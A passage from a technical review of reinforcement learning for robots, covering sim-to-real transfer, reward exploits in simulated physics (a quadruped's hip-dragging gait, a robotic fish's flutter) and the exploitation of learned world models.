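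If the true objective is to get the can beside the pot without moving the pot, pushing the can achieves it but shoving the pot does not. If lifting the can matters for its own sake, perhaps because the table scratches easily, neither push is good enough. The pass-or-fail reward is the same in all these cases. Prism-GRPO's quality term happens to distinguish the two pushes, because it penalizes hard contact with the pot but not contact with the can.

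The two behaviours also came from nearly the same training method, since Deng and colleagues built on SimpleVLA-RL. Li and colleagues wanted the policy to explore, so they made its actions more random and left out a common penalty for straying from the starting policy. Exploring more helps a policy find better solutions than its demonstrators used, but it also gives the policy more chances to find loopholes. Their hardware tests covered other tasks, so we don't know whether a real can would slide to the pot or tip over.

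### Reinforcement learning against imitation

Several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning helps robots cope with new conditions. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a simulated pick-and-place task. Both methods started from OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model. The supervised version copied 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that computes paths for the arm, and adding more demonstrations no longer helped. The reinforcement learning version practised with PPO and earned a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. Training varied the tables, the objects and their positions. The table gives success rates averaged over three seeds.

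| Test condition | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Unseen table | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Unseen object | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Unseen starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The reinforcement-trained policy was already ahead in familiar conditions, so a fairer comparison is the share of that success rate each policy kept in new ones. On an unseen table, both kept about 90 percent. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the supervised policy kept 43 percent and the reinforcement-trained policy kept 85 percent. The reinforcement-trained policy was therefore better mostly at movement, and hardly any better at coping with new visual surroundings.

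Liu and colleagues attribute this to what each policy experienced. The planner's demonstrations contained no failed grasps, and the supervised policy continued its movement after missing an object. The other policy had missed many times in training and had learned to try again. It had also moved through more of the workspace. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) complicates this explanation by reporting that attempts as a whole grew more alike during reinforcement fine-tuning, even though the successful ones grew more varied.

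The paper acknowledges that its comparison covers only one kind of task, entirely in simulation, and that human demonstrations might have included some of the corrections missing from the planner's. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since PPO consistently did better than GRPO in this study. Reinforcement learning also takes far more compute, a trade-off that *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to improve.

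Li and colleagues nonetheless found a similar advantage with GRPO. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and trained on nine tasks at a time while holding out a tenth. In the suite with the most varied goals, further supervised training reduced success on all three held-out tasks to zero, while reinforcement learning raised it by 5 to 15 percentage points. In another suite, reinforcement learning raised success on one held-out task from 43.3 to 71.8 percent. Both methods began with a model that had seen one demonstration per task. This starting point matters because reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing when the initial success rate was below 5 percent.

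Some of the improvement carried over to hardware. Li and colleagues trained policies only in simulation, then tested them on real Piper arms, running each of four tasks 50 times against backgrounds absent from training. Average success rose from 17.5 percent after supervised training to 38.5 percent after reinforcement learning. On bowl stacking, it rose from 38 to 70 percent. Pass-or-fail training in a simulator can therefore improve performance on real robots, even though the same kind of reward allowed the shove.

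### Anchoring the policy to real demonstrations

The hardware results are stronger when some of the training data comes from the real robot. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, first train a model on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. They then continue with reinforcement learning in simulation, but add a term that penalises the policy for departing from the real demonstrations:

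total loss = reinforcement loss + β × imitation loss on real data

Training lowers the total loss, and β sets how strongly the real data constrains the policy. The method, RL-Co, used 20 to 50 real demonstrations for each of four tasks. The table gives average success on a physical Franka arm for OpenVLA and for π0.5, a newer model from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
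|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| RL-Co | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 24 and 20 percentage points over supervised training with the same demonstrations. In a pick-and-place task with unfamiliar objects and starting poses, RL-Co's success rate also fell less than those of the supervised methods.

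Real data was essential to RL-Co's performance. On pick-and-place with π0.5, it succeeded in 81.3 percent of trials, but only 6.3 percent when real demonstrations were removed from both stages. Heavily varying the simulated scenery did little better, at 10.9 percent. Li and colleagues obtained useful transfer without real data, but they used different tasks, a different simulator and a different arm, so the two results do not show which difference was decisive.

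Shi and colleagues tested one trained policy per condition in two sessions, with 10 trials per session for each drawer task, so the averages are more trustworthy than the figures for single tasks. An anchor of this kind might also make shoving less likely, since the demonstrations would contain none, but the experiment measured success rates and can't show whether this happens.

### Does fine-tuning make policies brittle?

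*RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a less favourable view, arguing that ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning often over-adapts a model to the dynamics of its training environment, so that even slight disturbances cause failures. Its method adds two penalties to PPO. One grows when a small change in the observation greatly changes the probability of an action, and the other grows when an update changes the policy's actions abruptly.

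They support the penalties with a mathematical limit on how much return a policy can lose when it is disturbed. The limit contains the factor L^H, where H is the number of steps and L is the most by which one step can magnify a small difference between two states. If L is 1.05 and an attempt lasts 200 steps, the factor is about 17,000. A limit this loose helps identify what to penalise, but is little help in estimating how brittle a given robot will be. The assumption that L bounds this magnification is also harder to justify when the arm touches objects, because an arm that just clips a pot and one that just misses leave the pot in very different places.

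In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 10,030 variations of the LIBERO tasks to compare ten models directly. They changed the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality and the arrangement of objects. One of the models, RIPT-VLA, was OpenVLA-OFT with additional reinforcement learning from a pass-or-fail reward. The team also trained a version on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations.

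| Policy | Camera moved | Starting pose changed | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 69.6% |
| RIPT-VLA | 55.2% | 31.2% | 68.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 55.6% | 21.7% | 67.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with varied demonstrations | 92.8% | 30.3% | 79.5% |

Reinforcement learning made almost no difference in LIBERO-Plus. The fall of 1.2 points is weak evidence of over-adaptation, but LIBERO-Plus also doesn't show the large improvement that Liu and colleagues found. The results differ most for the arm's starting pose, where reinforcement learning more than doubled success in their experiment but had no effect in LIBERO-Plus.

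The two policies had very different opportunities to learn. OpenVLA-OFT already passed 97.1 percent of the standard LIBERO tests. At that rate, nearly four in five groups of eight attempts would contain only successes, and RIPT-VLA's training discards such groups, so the policy's training would have included few failures it could learn to recover from. Liu and colleagues started with a weaker policy, varied the scenes and let it fail often. They also used a different algorithm, and no experiment has yet separated the effects of these differences.

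Supervised models were brittle too, so reinforcement learning cannot be the main cause. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction from one grocery item to another, success fell almost to zero, and the models usually still fetched the original item. Varied demonstrations helped mostly where they resembled the test. Success with a moved camera rose to 92.8 percent when the demonstrations included extra camera angles only 5 degrees from those in the benchmark. Success from new starting poses, which the demonstrations did not include, remained near 30 percent.

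Newer models still have this problem. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces a model that succeeded in 88.1 percent of LIBERO-Plus attempts with sensor noise but 9.8 percent with a moved camera. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 fell from 63 to 29 percent as the camera shifted further, and from 59.5 to 16.5 percent as errors in the reported position of the robot's hand grew.

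*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps the tasks the same and changes only the robot's hardware and set-up, such as the camera mounting, the strength of the motors' response and the height of the table. Across nine models, average success fell from 93.2 percent to 76.7 percent under moderate changes and 50.9 percent under the most severe. Training on altered images did not help with faults that left the images unchanged, such as a motor responding more weakly than it did in training.

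## A quadruped and a robotic fish whose gaits exploited simulated physics

Walking and swimming robots can also exploit simulator errors. A four-legged robot ran fast in simulation, but the physical robot fell at the start. The engineers of a robotic fish expected a similar failure, so they blocked the suspect gait before trying it in water.

### A language model that writes rewards

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to write the reward as computer code and keep revising it, which an engineer usually does. The main robot was the Unitree Go1, a small quadruped with 12 motorised joints, and its task was to run forward at 2 metres per second. DrEureka builds on an earlier system called Eureka, which ran the following loop.

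1. GPT-4 receives the task description and details of the simulator's code, and writes several candidate rewards.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
3. A fixed formula, separate from the candidate rewards, scores each policy in simulation.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its score and a record of how each term changed during training, and writes the next batch.

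At the end, the program keeps the reward and policy with the highest score. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of tasks across 29 simulated environments, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) of programs that language models write for robots.

The loop contains two proxies, since the reward trains the policy and the score then selects the reward. For the Go1, the score at each time step was

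score = exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25)

where v is the forward speed in metres per second. It equals 1 at exactly 2 metres per second and falls towards 0 on either side. Posture, effort and smoothness do not enter into it. Ma and colleagues point out that a policy can often raise its simulated score by over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally. A reward that discourages such behaviour gives up some of that score, so the loop tends to discard it in favour of one without safety terms.

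Ma and colleagues put the safety requirements into GPT-4's instructions. They asked for a steady policy that keeps the torso level and about 0.34 metres above the ground, moves the legs smoothly and avoids the joint limits. An engineer could instead add safety terms to the winning reward afterwards, but would have to choose the terms and their weights by hand, and too large a weight can produce a robot that hardly moves.

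### Fast in simulation, face down on the track

To test whether the safety instruction mattered, the researchers ran the loop with and without it. They trained both policies without domain randomisation so that it could not affect the comparison. The table gives average forward speeds and standard deviations.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
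| Task and safety | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Task only | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The task-only policy ran with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. On the real track it fell forward at the starting line, while the other policy also lost speed but still walked.

The selection formula favored the wrong gait. If each policy had held its average simulated speed throughout, the dragging gait would have scored 0.89 per step and the safer one 0.70.

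The two final rewards differ in their terms and in how they combine them. In the table below, d is the difference between the robot's speed and 2 metres per second.

| Quantity | Task only | Task and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | exp(−d²/2) | exp(−d) |
| Change from one action to the next | −0.25 × change | exp(−0.1 × change) |
| Rotation of the body | −0.25 × rate of rotation | no term |
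| Torso height | no term | exp(−5 × distance from 0.34 m) |
| Tilt | no term | exp(−5 × tilt) |
| Joint limits | no term | 0 if any joint exceeds its limit, otherwise 1 |
| Combination | added together | multiplied together |

Even the task-only reward discouraged jerky actions and body rotation, but it had no term for the body's height or tilt. A robot sliding on its hip at a constant angle rotates very little, so the rotation term would barely penalize it. Under the other reward, carrying the torso 10 centimetres too low would cut the total reward by 39 percent, and pushing one joint past its limit would reduce it to zero for that step.

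Multiplying the terms also limits how much speed can compensate for a penalty elsewhere, compared with adding them. No factor exceeds 1, so even at perfect speed the total cannot exceed the height factor or any other. The experiment does not show whether the extra terms or the multiplication did more to prevent dragging. It also compares only one final reward from each version of the instruction, and a second search without the safety instruction might have produced a different gait.

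Each added term corresponds to a phrase in the safety instruction. GPT-4 turned the requirements into working code and balanced them against speed, but a person had specified that the torso should stay up and level.

Ma and colleagues say the dragging exploits the simulation, but they do not identify which part of the simulated physics allowed it. How much of the failure came from the proxy and how much from the transfer to hardware depends on the true objective. If that objective included a natural gait, the policy had already failed in simulation, and the score did not reflect this. If only speed mattered, the policy succeeded in simulation and the entire loss came from the move to hardware.

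### Automated reward design in 2025 and 2026

Later systems have tried to capture what a speed score leaves out, mostly by using a second model to evaluate the trained robot's behaviour. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) replaces the hand-written score with a vision-language model that chooses between policies. *RDA* (2026) evaluates videos of each policy and passes the findings back to the reward writer. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, GPT-4.1 rated how well the behaviour matched the instructions at 0.70 for RDA and 0.47 for Eureka, according to the survey by Li and colleagues.

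In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) try to prevent almost exactly the Go1's failure. Their example is a quadruped that is supposed to trot but pulls itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag. ROOT reviews a video of every trained gait and records earlier rewards and their results, so that it can return to a promising reward. On three simulated gaits, ROOT averaged 51 percent on an accuracy score based largely on when the feet touched the ground. It averaged 11 percent without the record, and 2 percent without the record or the video review.

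The researchers also ran a ROOT policy on a physical Unitree Go2, where it kept the alternating diagonal steps of a trot. They compared it with the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-written reward, but did not run any of the competing reward-writing systems on the robot. The test therefore shows that the trot transferred, but not that the video review was the reason.

Models that score video also make mistakes. In tests by Sadikoglu and colleagues, a panel of models gave one competing system's trot 3.94 out of 5 for style and coordination, although its measured accuracy was zero. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) found that four commercial vision-language models gave higher scores to humanoid clips with more joint acceleration, which means jerkier motion. The average correlation between score and acceleration was 0.66. Using such scores as a reward could push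 a robot towards movements that wear out its motors.

Fu and colleagues therefore compute smoothness from the simulator's data and keep it separate from the video score. In one long run, this lowered joint acceleration by 59.5 percent compared with a system that relied on the video score. When they repeated the training from scratch with three seeds, the reduction was 7.2 percent and not statistically significant. The improvement also did not carry over to a second simulator.

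Better search may make the problem worse. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six reward-writing methods under equal training budgets and tests 30 design choices, only four of which clearly helped. Of 67 policies for humanoid walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reference reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In a simulated care task, one policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers hypothesize that stronger reward-writing methods will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

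Other projects give the language model less freedom. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), language models propose rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. The method then uses recordings of expert gaits to set the numbers in each rule and to remove rules that the experts repeatedly break. It has not yet been tested on a physical quadruped. The coding agent in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) copies and tunes reward terms from published robot code rather than inventing its own, so it benefits from penalties that people have already tried.

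Unlike these changes, ENPIRE, a system described in the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), tests policies on the real robot while improving them. With human feedback, it first builds ways to reset the robot, check its results and keep it safe. Coding agents then inspect real attempts and revise the policy or the training code. A gait that made the robot fall at the start line would get a poor result in these tests, though every test would take robot time.

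### A fish that could swim by fluttering

In the second case, described in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a soft robotic fish at ETH Zurich to swim to a target. A single motor pulls two tendons that bend a thin plastic tail from side to side. The reward at each step was minus the distance to the target, with a small penalty for large actions and a bonus of 1,000 for coming within 5 centimetres. This reward was not the main problem, because a policy can hardly score well on it without reaching the target.

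The simulated water was much less reliable. A real fish gets thrust from the vortices its moving tail sheds. Simulating the whole flow is too slow for the millions of practice steps that reinforcement learning needs, so the team used a model that computes the force from the tail's velocity at each instant and does not track the wake. They fitted the model's 15 coefficients to recordings of the real fish swimming.

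For a tail that swings with amplitude A, f times a second, the peak speed is

v = A × 2πf

and the simulated thrust is proportional to v². Suppose the tail swings 6 centimetres to each side once a second. Its peak speed is 0.06 × 2π × 1, or about 0.38 metres per second. A flutter of 6 millimetres at ten beats a second gives 0.006 × 2π × 10, which is the same speed and therefore the same thrust. (These amplitudes are made up for illustration.) The simulator cannot tell the two strokes apart, although real water probably would.

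When the policy commanded the motor directly, it settled on the fast flutter. Limiting the motor's speed would not have prevented this, because a smaller stroke at a higher frequency has the same speed. Smoothing the commands reduces the amplitude, but the policy can compensate by raising the frequency further.

Maloney and colleagues instead put a gait generator between the policy and the motor. It produces a repeating wave:

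motor angle = c + a₁ cos φ + b₁ sin φ + a₂ cos 2φ + b₂ sin 2φ

The policy chooses the centre c, the four wave sizes and the rate at which φ advances. During training that rate could not exceed 4 cycles per second, the top of the 1 to 4 hertz band in which the team had fitted the fluid model, so the policy had to make larger strokes to swim faster.

The researchers then measured how much of the tail's velocity power lay below 4 hertz. Velocity power describes how strongly each frequency contributes to the tail's speed. They used speed rather than angle because speed determines the simulated thrust and because a tiny flutter hardly shows up in the angle.

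| Motion | Velocity power below 4 Hz |
|---|---|
| Recordings used to fit the fluid model | 92% |
| Gait generator, in simulation | 97% |
| Direct control, in simulation | 44% |
| Direct control with smoothing, swimming forward | 93% |
| Direct control with smoothing, gait reversed | 68% |
| Gait generator, on the real fish | 62% |

The generator caps the chosen rate at 4 hertz, but its second wave runs at twice that rate, so by the formula it can reach 8 hertz. The policy rarely exceeded 4 hertz in simulation. The share was lower on the real fish partly because the team mistakenly set the cap to 6 hertz at deployment, which made every commanded frequency 1.5 times higher than intended. Correcting for this raises the share to 77 percent. Irregular timing in the motor's sensor also makes the measured share a lower bound, but the researchers could not explain all of the remaining difference.

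The simulated policies also trained with different fluid fits and motor models, so the percentages give each policy's final result but don't isolate the effect of the generator.

### Results from the pool

The team put the gait-generator policy on the fish without further training and released the fish in an outdoor pool of about 5.5 by 2.7 metres. An overhead camera tracked the fish and the target. In some runs the team disturbed the fish, for instance by prodding it with a stick, releasing it with a spin or stirring the water.

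| | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 22 | 8 |
| Came within 5 cm of the target | 11 | 5 |
| Came within 20 cm of the target | 13 | 7 |

The fish succeeded more often when it was disturbed, but the researchers placed the targets by hand, so the two sets of runs may have differed in difficulty. The counts therefore don't show that prodding helps, and they don't estimate how often the fish would reach a randomly chosen target.

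In the pool, the fish reached some targets outside the range used in training. Training targets had appeared up to 120 degrees to either side and up to 2.5 metres away, but the fish reached targets at 158 and 175 degrees, almost directly behind it, and one 2.8 metres away. Maloney and colleagues attribute this to the policy's input, which includes the target's position relative to the fish. The policy learns to reduce that distance, so a target behind the fish is a larger error of the same kind it was trained to correct.

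Yet the fish missed all four targets between 90 and 120 degrees, although these angles were within its training range. Reaching them required a tighter turn than the generator could produce in a pool that size. The fish followed a target moved by hand, but completed a clean figure of eight in only one of ten attempts.

The policy transferred to the real robot even though much else about the simulation was wrong. The simulated motor responded almost perfectly, while the real one was slow and delayed by about 14 milliseconds. The deployed generator also allowed strokes 2.7 times smaller than in training. The researchers argue that the policy coped because it kept correcting its course and could only choose among gaits that the fluid model roughly covered.

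The researchers never ran the direct-control policy on the physical fish. They expected its flutter to fail in real water, but no experiment has shown that it does. The real motor might not have reproduced such a rapid movement. A fair test would run both kinds of control on the same fish after training them with the same fluid and motor models. The weakness in the fish's simulated physics is known, unlike the physical cause of the Go1's demonstrated failure.

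### Penalties, randomised physics and limits on movement

Engineers can penalise a bad movement, randomise the physics so that the movement no longer earns a high reward, or make it impossible. The Go1's safety reward is an example of a penalty. Penalties are flexible, and a robot may need only a few. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that a small set of reward terms, together with randomised dynamics and random pushes, was enough to get two kinds of humanoid walking. Earlier work often used more than 20 terms.

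But someone has to know which movement to penalise and by how much, and the right amount can change with the simulator. Fu and colleagues found that a coarser physics time step made measured joint acceleration nearly five times higher. They also copied a bonus for standing to a smaller humanoid, the Unitree G1, but kept its required height of 1.1 metres. The G1 stands at about 0.79 metres, so it could not earn the bonus until they corrected the threshold.

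A related approach is to limit the reward for suspicious results. In a second DrEureka task, a robot hand had to turn a cube, and the simulator sometimes produced extreme spinning speeds. Ma and colleagues capped the task score at 0.25 radians per second, so a glitch could not produce a higher score than an ordinary turn.

Randomisation made the Go1 faster. With the same safety reward, the average speed on the robot rose from 1.21 metres per second without randomisation to 1.66 across 16 randomised set-ups that GPT-4 designed. The best of the 16 averaged 1.83, compared with 1.32 for a policy trained with a human-designed reward and randomisation.

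DrEureka first changed one physical property at a time and recorded the values at which an initial policy still worked. GPT-4 then chose narrower ranges for the properties within those limits. When it lacked this information, 15 of its 16 set-ups produced jerky and dangerous policies, many of which immediately triggered the motors' power protection.

Randomisation would help less with the fish. The team varied the fluid coefficients by 20 percent during training. But as long as thrust depends only on v², changing a coefficient scales the thrust of the slow stroke and the flutter equally, so every randomised pool would contain the same loophole. To close it, the team would have to vary the form of the fluid law, for example by including a wake in some simulations.

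The gait generator needed no penalty weight or better fluid model, but the team had to know where their existing model was valid. The generator probably also made the fish somewhat less agile, as the missed turns suggest. A frequency limit blocks only exploits that rely on rapid movement. A quadruped can drag its hip at a slow, regular pace, so a similar limit on the Go1's legs might not have prevented its bad gait.

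### When realism gets in the way of learning

In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), at the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, argue that efforts to make training realistic can prevent a robot from learning. They argue that heavy randomisation makes policies overly cautious, and that many teams have responded by investing in a single, carefully measured simulator. Those teams then find it too expensive to switch, and train under every limit of the real machine from the first step.

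The objection applies most strongly to large robots. A walking policy usually explores by sending random target positions to the joints. In a light robot this produces a rapid stutter, which soon turns into steps. A heavy robot needs stiffer joint control to hold itself up, and the required stiffness K grows with mass times height. If every dimension grows by a factor c, then

K ∝ c³ × c = c⁴

while the maximum motor torque grows with the volume of the motor, as c³. A robot twice the size therefore needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque. Random targets quickly drive its motors to their limits, and the robot learns little from each attempt. Engineers can lower the stiffness to make learning easier, but the resulting policy transfers poorly.

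Morgenstein and colleagues propose training in two stages. In the first, a policy learns in an idealised simulator with soft joints and no friction, delay or torque limits, while a network learns to predict the robot's next pose. In the second, a new policy trains in an accurate simulator, where it is rewarded for matching the predicted poses using forces that the real robot could produce. The second stage should also remove some exploits, since the new policy cannot match a movement that only works with unlimited torque.

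The DrEureka experiments partly support the objection. When Ma and colleagues randomised over the full ranges in which the first policy had worked, the robot averaged 1.43 metres per second, compared with 1.66 for GPT-4's narrower ranges. But these policies exerted more torque, so they were not conservative. The quadruped also learned to balance on a yoga ball in a simulator that treated the ball as a rigid solid. On a real, soft ball, it stayed up for an average of 15 seconds, with a horizontal tether for safety.

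The yoga ball and fish experiments both show that a policy can transfer from a crude simulator. Neither team trained the same robot in a more accurate simulator as well, so the experiments do not show that greater accuracy would have hindered learning. Morgenstein and colleagues used their method to train Apptronik's Apollo humanoid and deployed the walking policy without further training. They report no hardware measurements and no comparison with a policy trained only in the accurate simulator, so the size of the method's benefit is still unknown.

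## Policies trained inside a learned simulator

The simulators described so far calculate movement from equations that engineers wrote. A learned simulator, also called a world model, replaces the equations with a neural network that predicts what follows an action. Because the network learns from recordings, it can capture effects that are hard to describe with equations, such as the folding of cloth. The network also makes mistakes, and a policy trained inside it can learn to rely on them.

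### How a network replaces a physics engine

*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) describes such a network for the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and the Unitree G1 humanoid. For the ANYmal D, the network's input is the robot's last 32 states and joint commands. Each state has 45 numbers, including the body's speed and tilt and the angle, speed and torque of all 12 joints. The network predicts the state a fiftieth of a second later, along with ground contacts and whether the robot has fallen.

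In an "imagined" episode, the policy picks joint commands at each step, the network predicts the next state, and a formula computes the reward. The prediction then joins the history that the network reads for the following step. Each policy update used 4,096 imagined robots, each moving for 100 steps, or two seconds.

Since each prediction builds on earlier ones, errors can compound. As a rough model, suppose every step adds a new error e and multiplies the existing error by g. After h steps, the total is

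e(1 + g + g² + … + g^(h−1))

The error after 100 steps is 100e if g is 1, about 2,610e if g is 1.05, and about 20e if g is 0.95.

A common way to train these networks is to have them predict one step at a time from recorded states, so their own errors are never fed back to them during training. Li, Krause and Hutter instead trained theirs on eight-step runs of its own predictions. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, compared the two methods on recordings held out from training. The network trained on single steps had 10 percent less error than the other when predicting one step ahead, but twice as much after two seconds and five times as much after 7.4 seconds.

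### Why training finds the errors

Reinforcement learning favours actions whose results the network overestimates, as it does with hand-written physics. As the policy changes, it can also produce movements less like those in the recordings, for which the network is less reliable. Researchers call this model exploitation, which *RENEW* (2026) defines as finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to earn high returns that do not carry over to the true environment.

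*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let P be the true dynamics and Q the learned ones. Q is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

J_A(R, P) > J_B(R, P) but J_A(R, Q) < J_B(R, Q)

The reward R is the same throughout, so the reversal comes entirely from the dynamics. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, unless the two models rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A relaxed version of the condition can be guaranteed over a short enough horizon. The theorem shows that a misranked pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that the difference will matter for a robot.

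### Policies that walked only in imagination

Singh, an independent researcher working mostly on a 2017 laptop, looked for this problem in the Robotic World Model. The original authors had released their code, one trained network and a 200-second recording of simulated walking. Singh rebuilt the network, trained new copies on the recording, and trained walking policies inside them. Singh then tested the policies on a separate model of the ANYmal D, built by hand in the physics engine MuJoCo. The original authors' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this test, so a competent policy could walk in it.

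The table shows the results of a pilot with the released network and three rebuilt ones.

| Simulator used for training | Imagined return | Episodes with a fall in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Released network | 2.07 | 10% |
| Three rebuilt networks | 3.79 to 5.13 | 100% |

The policies that fell in all 80 MuJoCo episodes had the highest imagined returns. Inside the rebuilt networks, the same policies fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 imagined episodes. The reward was for the intended behavior, walking at the commanded speed, so the loss comes from the transfer part of the two-part gap described earlier.

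One likely cause is that the recording contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of one to learn from. Even when Singh gave them the robot's true movements just before a fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12 percent of cases. The policies had also strayed from the recorded movements. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original authors' policy. For the policy trained in the released network, the figure was 1.9 times.

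The missing falls may not explain the whole difference, because the released network also missed all eight of its own policy's falls that Singh checked. The rebuilt networks were also at a disadvantage because they trained on 7,991 transitions from one state to the next, compared with the 6 million that Li, Krause and Hutter report. The recording covered only about twenty combinations of speed and turning rate, and only 12.8 percent of the commands used in policy training were close to one of them.

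### Better predictions without better walking

Singh then generated a broader dataset of 6 million MuJoCo transitions and trained new networks on it from scratch. The best of these predicted the MuJoCo robot's movements more accurately than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the original paper's policy fell in 39 percent of imagined episodes inside this new network, while it never fell inside the released one.

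A further experiment changed the released network gradually. Singh trained copies of it a little more on MuJoCo data, then trained two or three policies inside each copy. The walking score for each time step was

score = exp(−(d² + w²)/0.25)

where d is the error in the robot's velocity and w the error in its turning rate. After a fall the score is 0. The original authors' policy averaged 0.94 and standing still 0.07. A copy failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

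| Extra training steps | Copies that passed, normal learning rate | Copies that passed, a tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 of 4 | not tested |
| 20 | 0 of 4 | not tested |
| 80 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| 160 | not tested | 0 of 2 |
| 320 | not tested | 0 of 2 |

All 18 copies predicted better than the released network one and eight steps ahead, but 13 failed. Singh measured these errors while the original authors' policy was walking normally. A policy in training stumbles through many other movements, and a network can get better at predicting normal walking but worse at predicting those. The horizon also matters, since only two copies were more accurate than the released network at 100 steps, the length of the policies' training runs.

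The reward that the original policy earned for following commands inside each simulator was a better guide to how well newly trained policies walked, with a rank correlation of 0.79. However, this test may only measure how far a copy has moved from the released network, and it requires a policy that already walks.

Singh does not know why the more accurate copies produced worse policies, and the main planned comparisons between accuracy checks were inconclusive. All 18 copies come from one network, and the work covers only one trotting gait on flat ground. The policies trained only briefly, so even those from the released network fell in about a third of episodes in the later tests. The experiments did not use a physical robot, and errors in the hand-built MuJoCo model could have affected the results.

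### Penalising what the network does not know

The released network includes a defence against exploitation from a follow-up project. In *Offline Robotic World Model* (2025), Li, Krause and Hutter gave the network five output heads that make separate predictions. The heads should agree on familiar movements and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so training subtracts their disagreement from the reward:

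penalised reward = r − λu

Here r is the ordinary reward, u is the disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5 or less, policies earned high imagined rewards but collided or failed to walk when tested outside the network. With λ at 2 or more, they mostly stood still. With λ at 1, they walked well.

Singh tested how well the disagreement matched the actual errors, first in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) and then in the audit. Predictions on which the heads disagreed more were usually worse, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error after 100 steps. But the disagreement was a poor estimate of the size of the error. The true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6 percent of the time, compared with the expected 68 percent or so. The released network may have trained on these same recordings, so its performance on new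 ones could differ.

To cover 68 percent of outcomes, the disagreement would have had to be 6.6 times as large after one step and 31 times as large after 100. Raising λ can't fully correct this, because any fixed λ penalises late errors too lightly compared with early ones. The disagreement is too small partly because the five heads share 89 percent of their parameters, which limits how much they can disagree, and partly because the program feeds them all the same averaged prediction at each step. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33 percent.

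A policy can also exploit the penalty. In one of the networks trained on 6 million transitions, the heads disagreed so much that the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. Over 2,000 updates, the average imagined episode shrank from 228 steps to 1 because the policy learned to end it immediately. Singh traced part of the problem to two mistakes in training these networks, which were scaling the robot's measurements incorrectly and making too few passes over the data.

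Adding a penalty did not produce a working policy from the small recording either. Singh trained a network with five heads on the recording, then trained two policies inside that network. One policy stood still, and the other fell in every episode.

### Legged robots that learned to walk this way

Li, Krause and Hutter nevertheless used policies trained in the original Robotic World Model to make a physical ANYmal D and Unitree G1 walk, without further training. On hardware, the policies scored 0.90 for following commands, the same as a policy trained in a conventional simulator.

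Their network had trained on far more varied data than Singh's rebuilt networks, drawn from policies running under many different dynamics. It also learned explicitly to predict falls, and it continued to train on the new policy's own attempts. Early in training, the imagined reward exceeded the true reward because the policy was exploiting small errors. The gap narrowed as new data arrived.

Those corrections required failures, averaging more than 20 collisions per training run. The researchers judged this too dangerous for a real robot and collected the new data in a physics simulator. The initial 6 million transitions also came from simulation. The hardware result shows that a learned simulator can produce a deployable policy, but the data in this case still came from conventional physics simulation.

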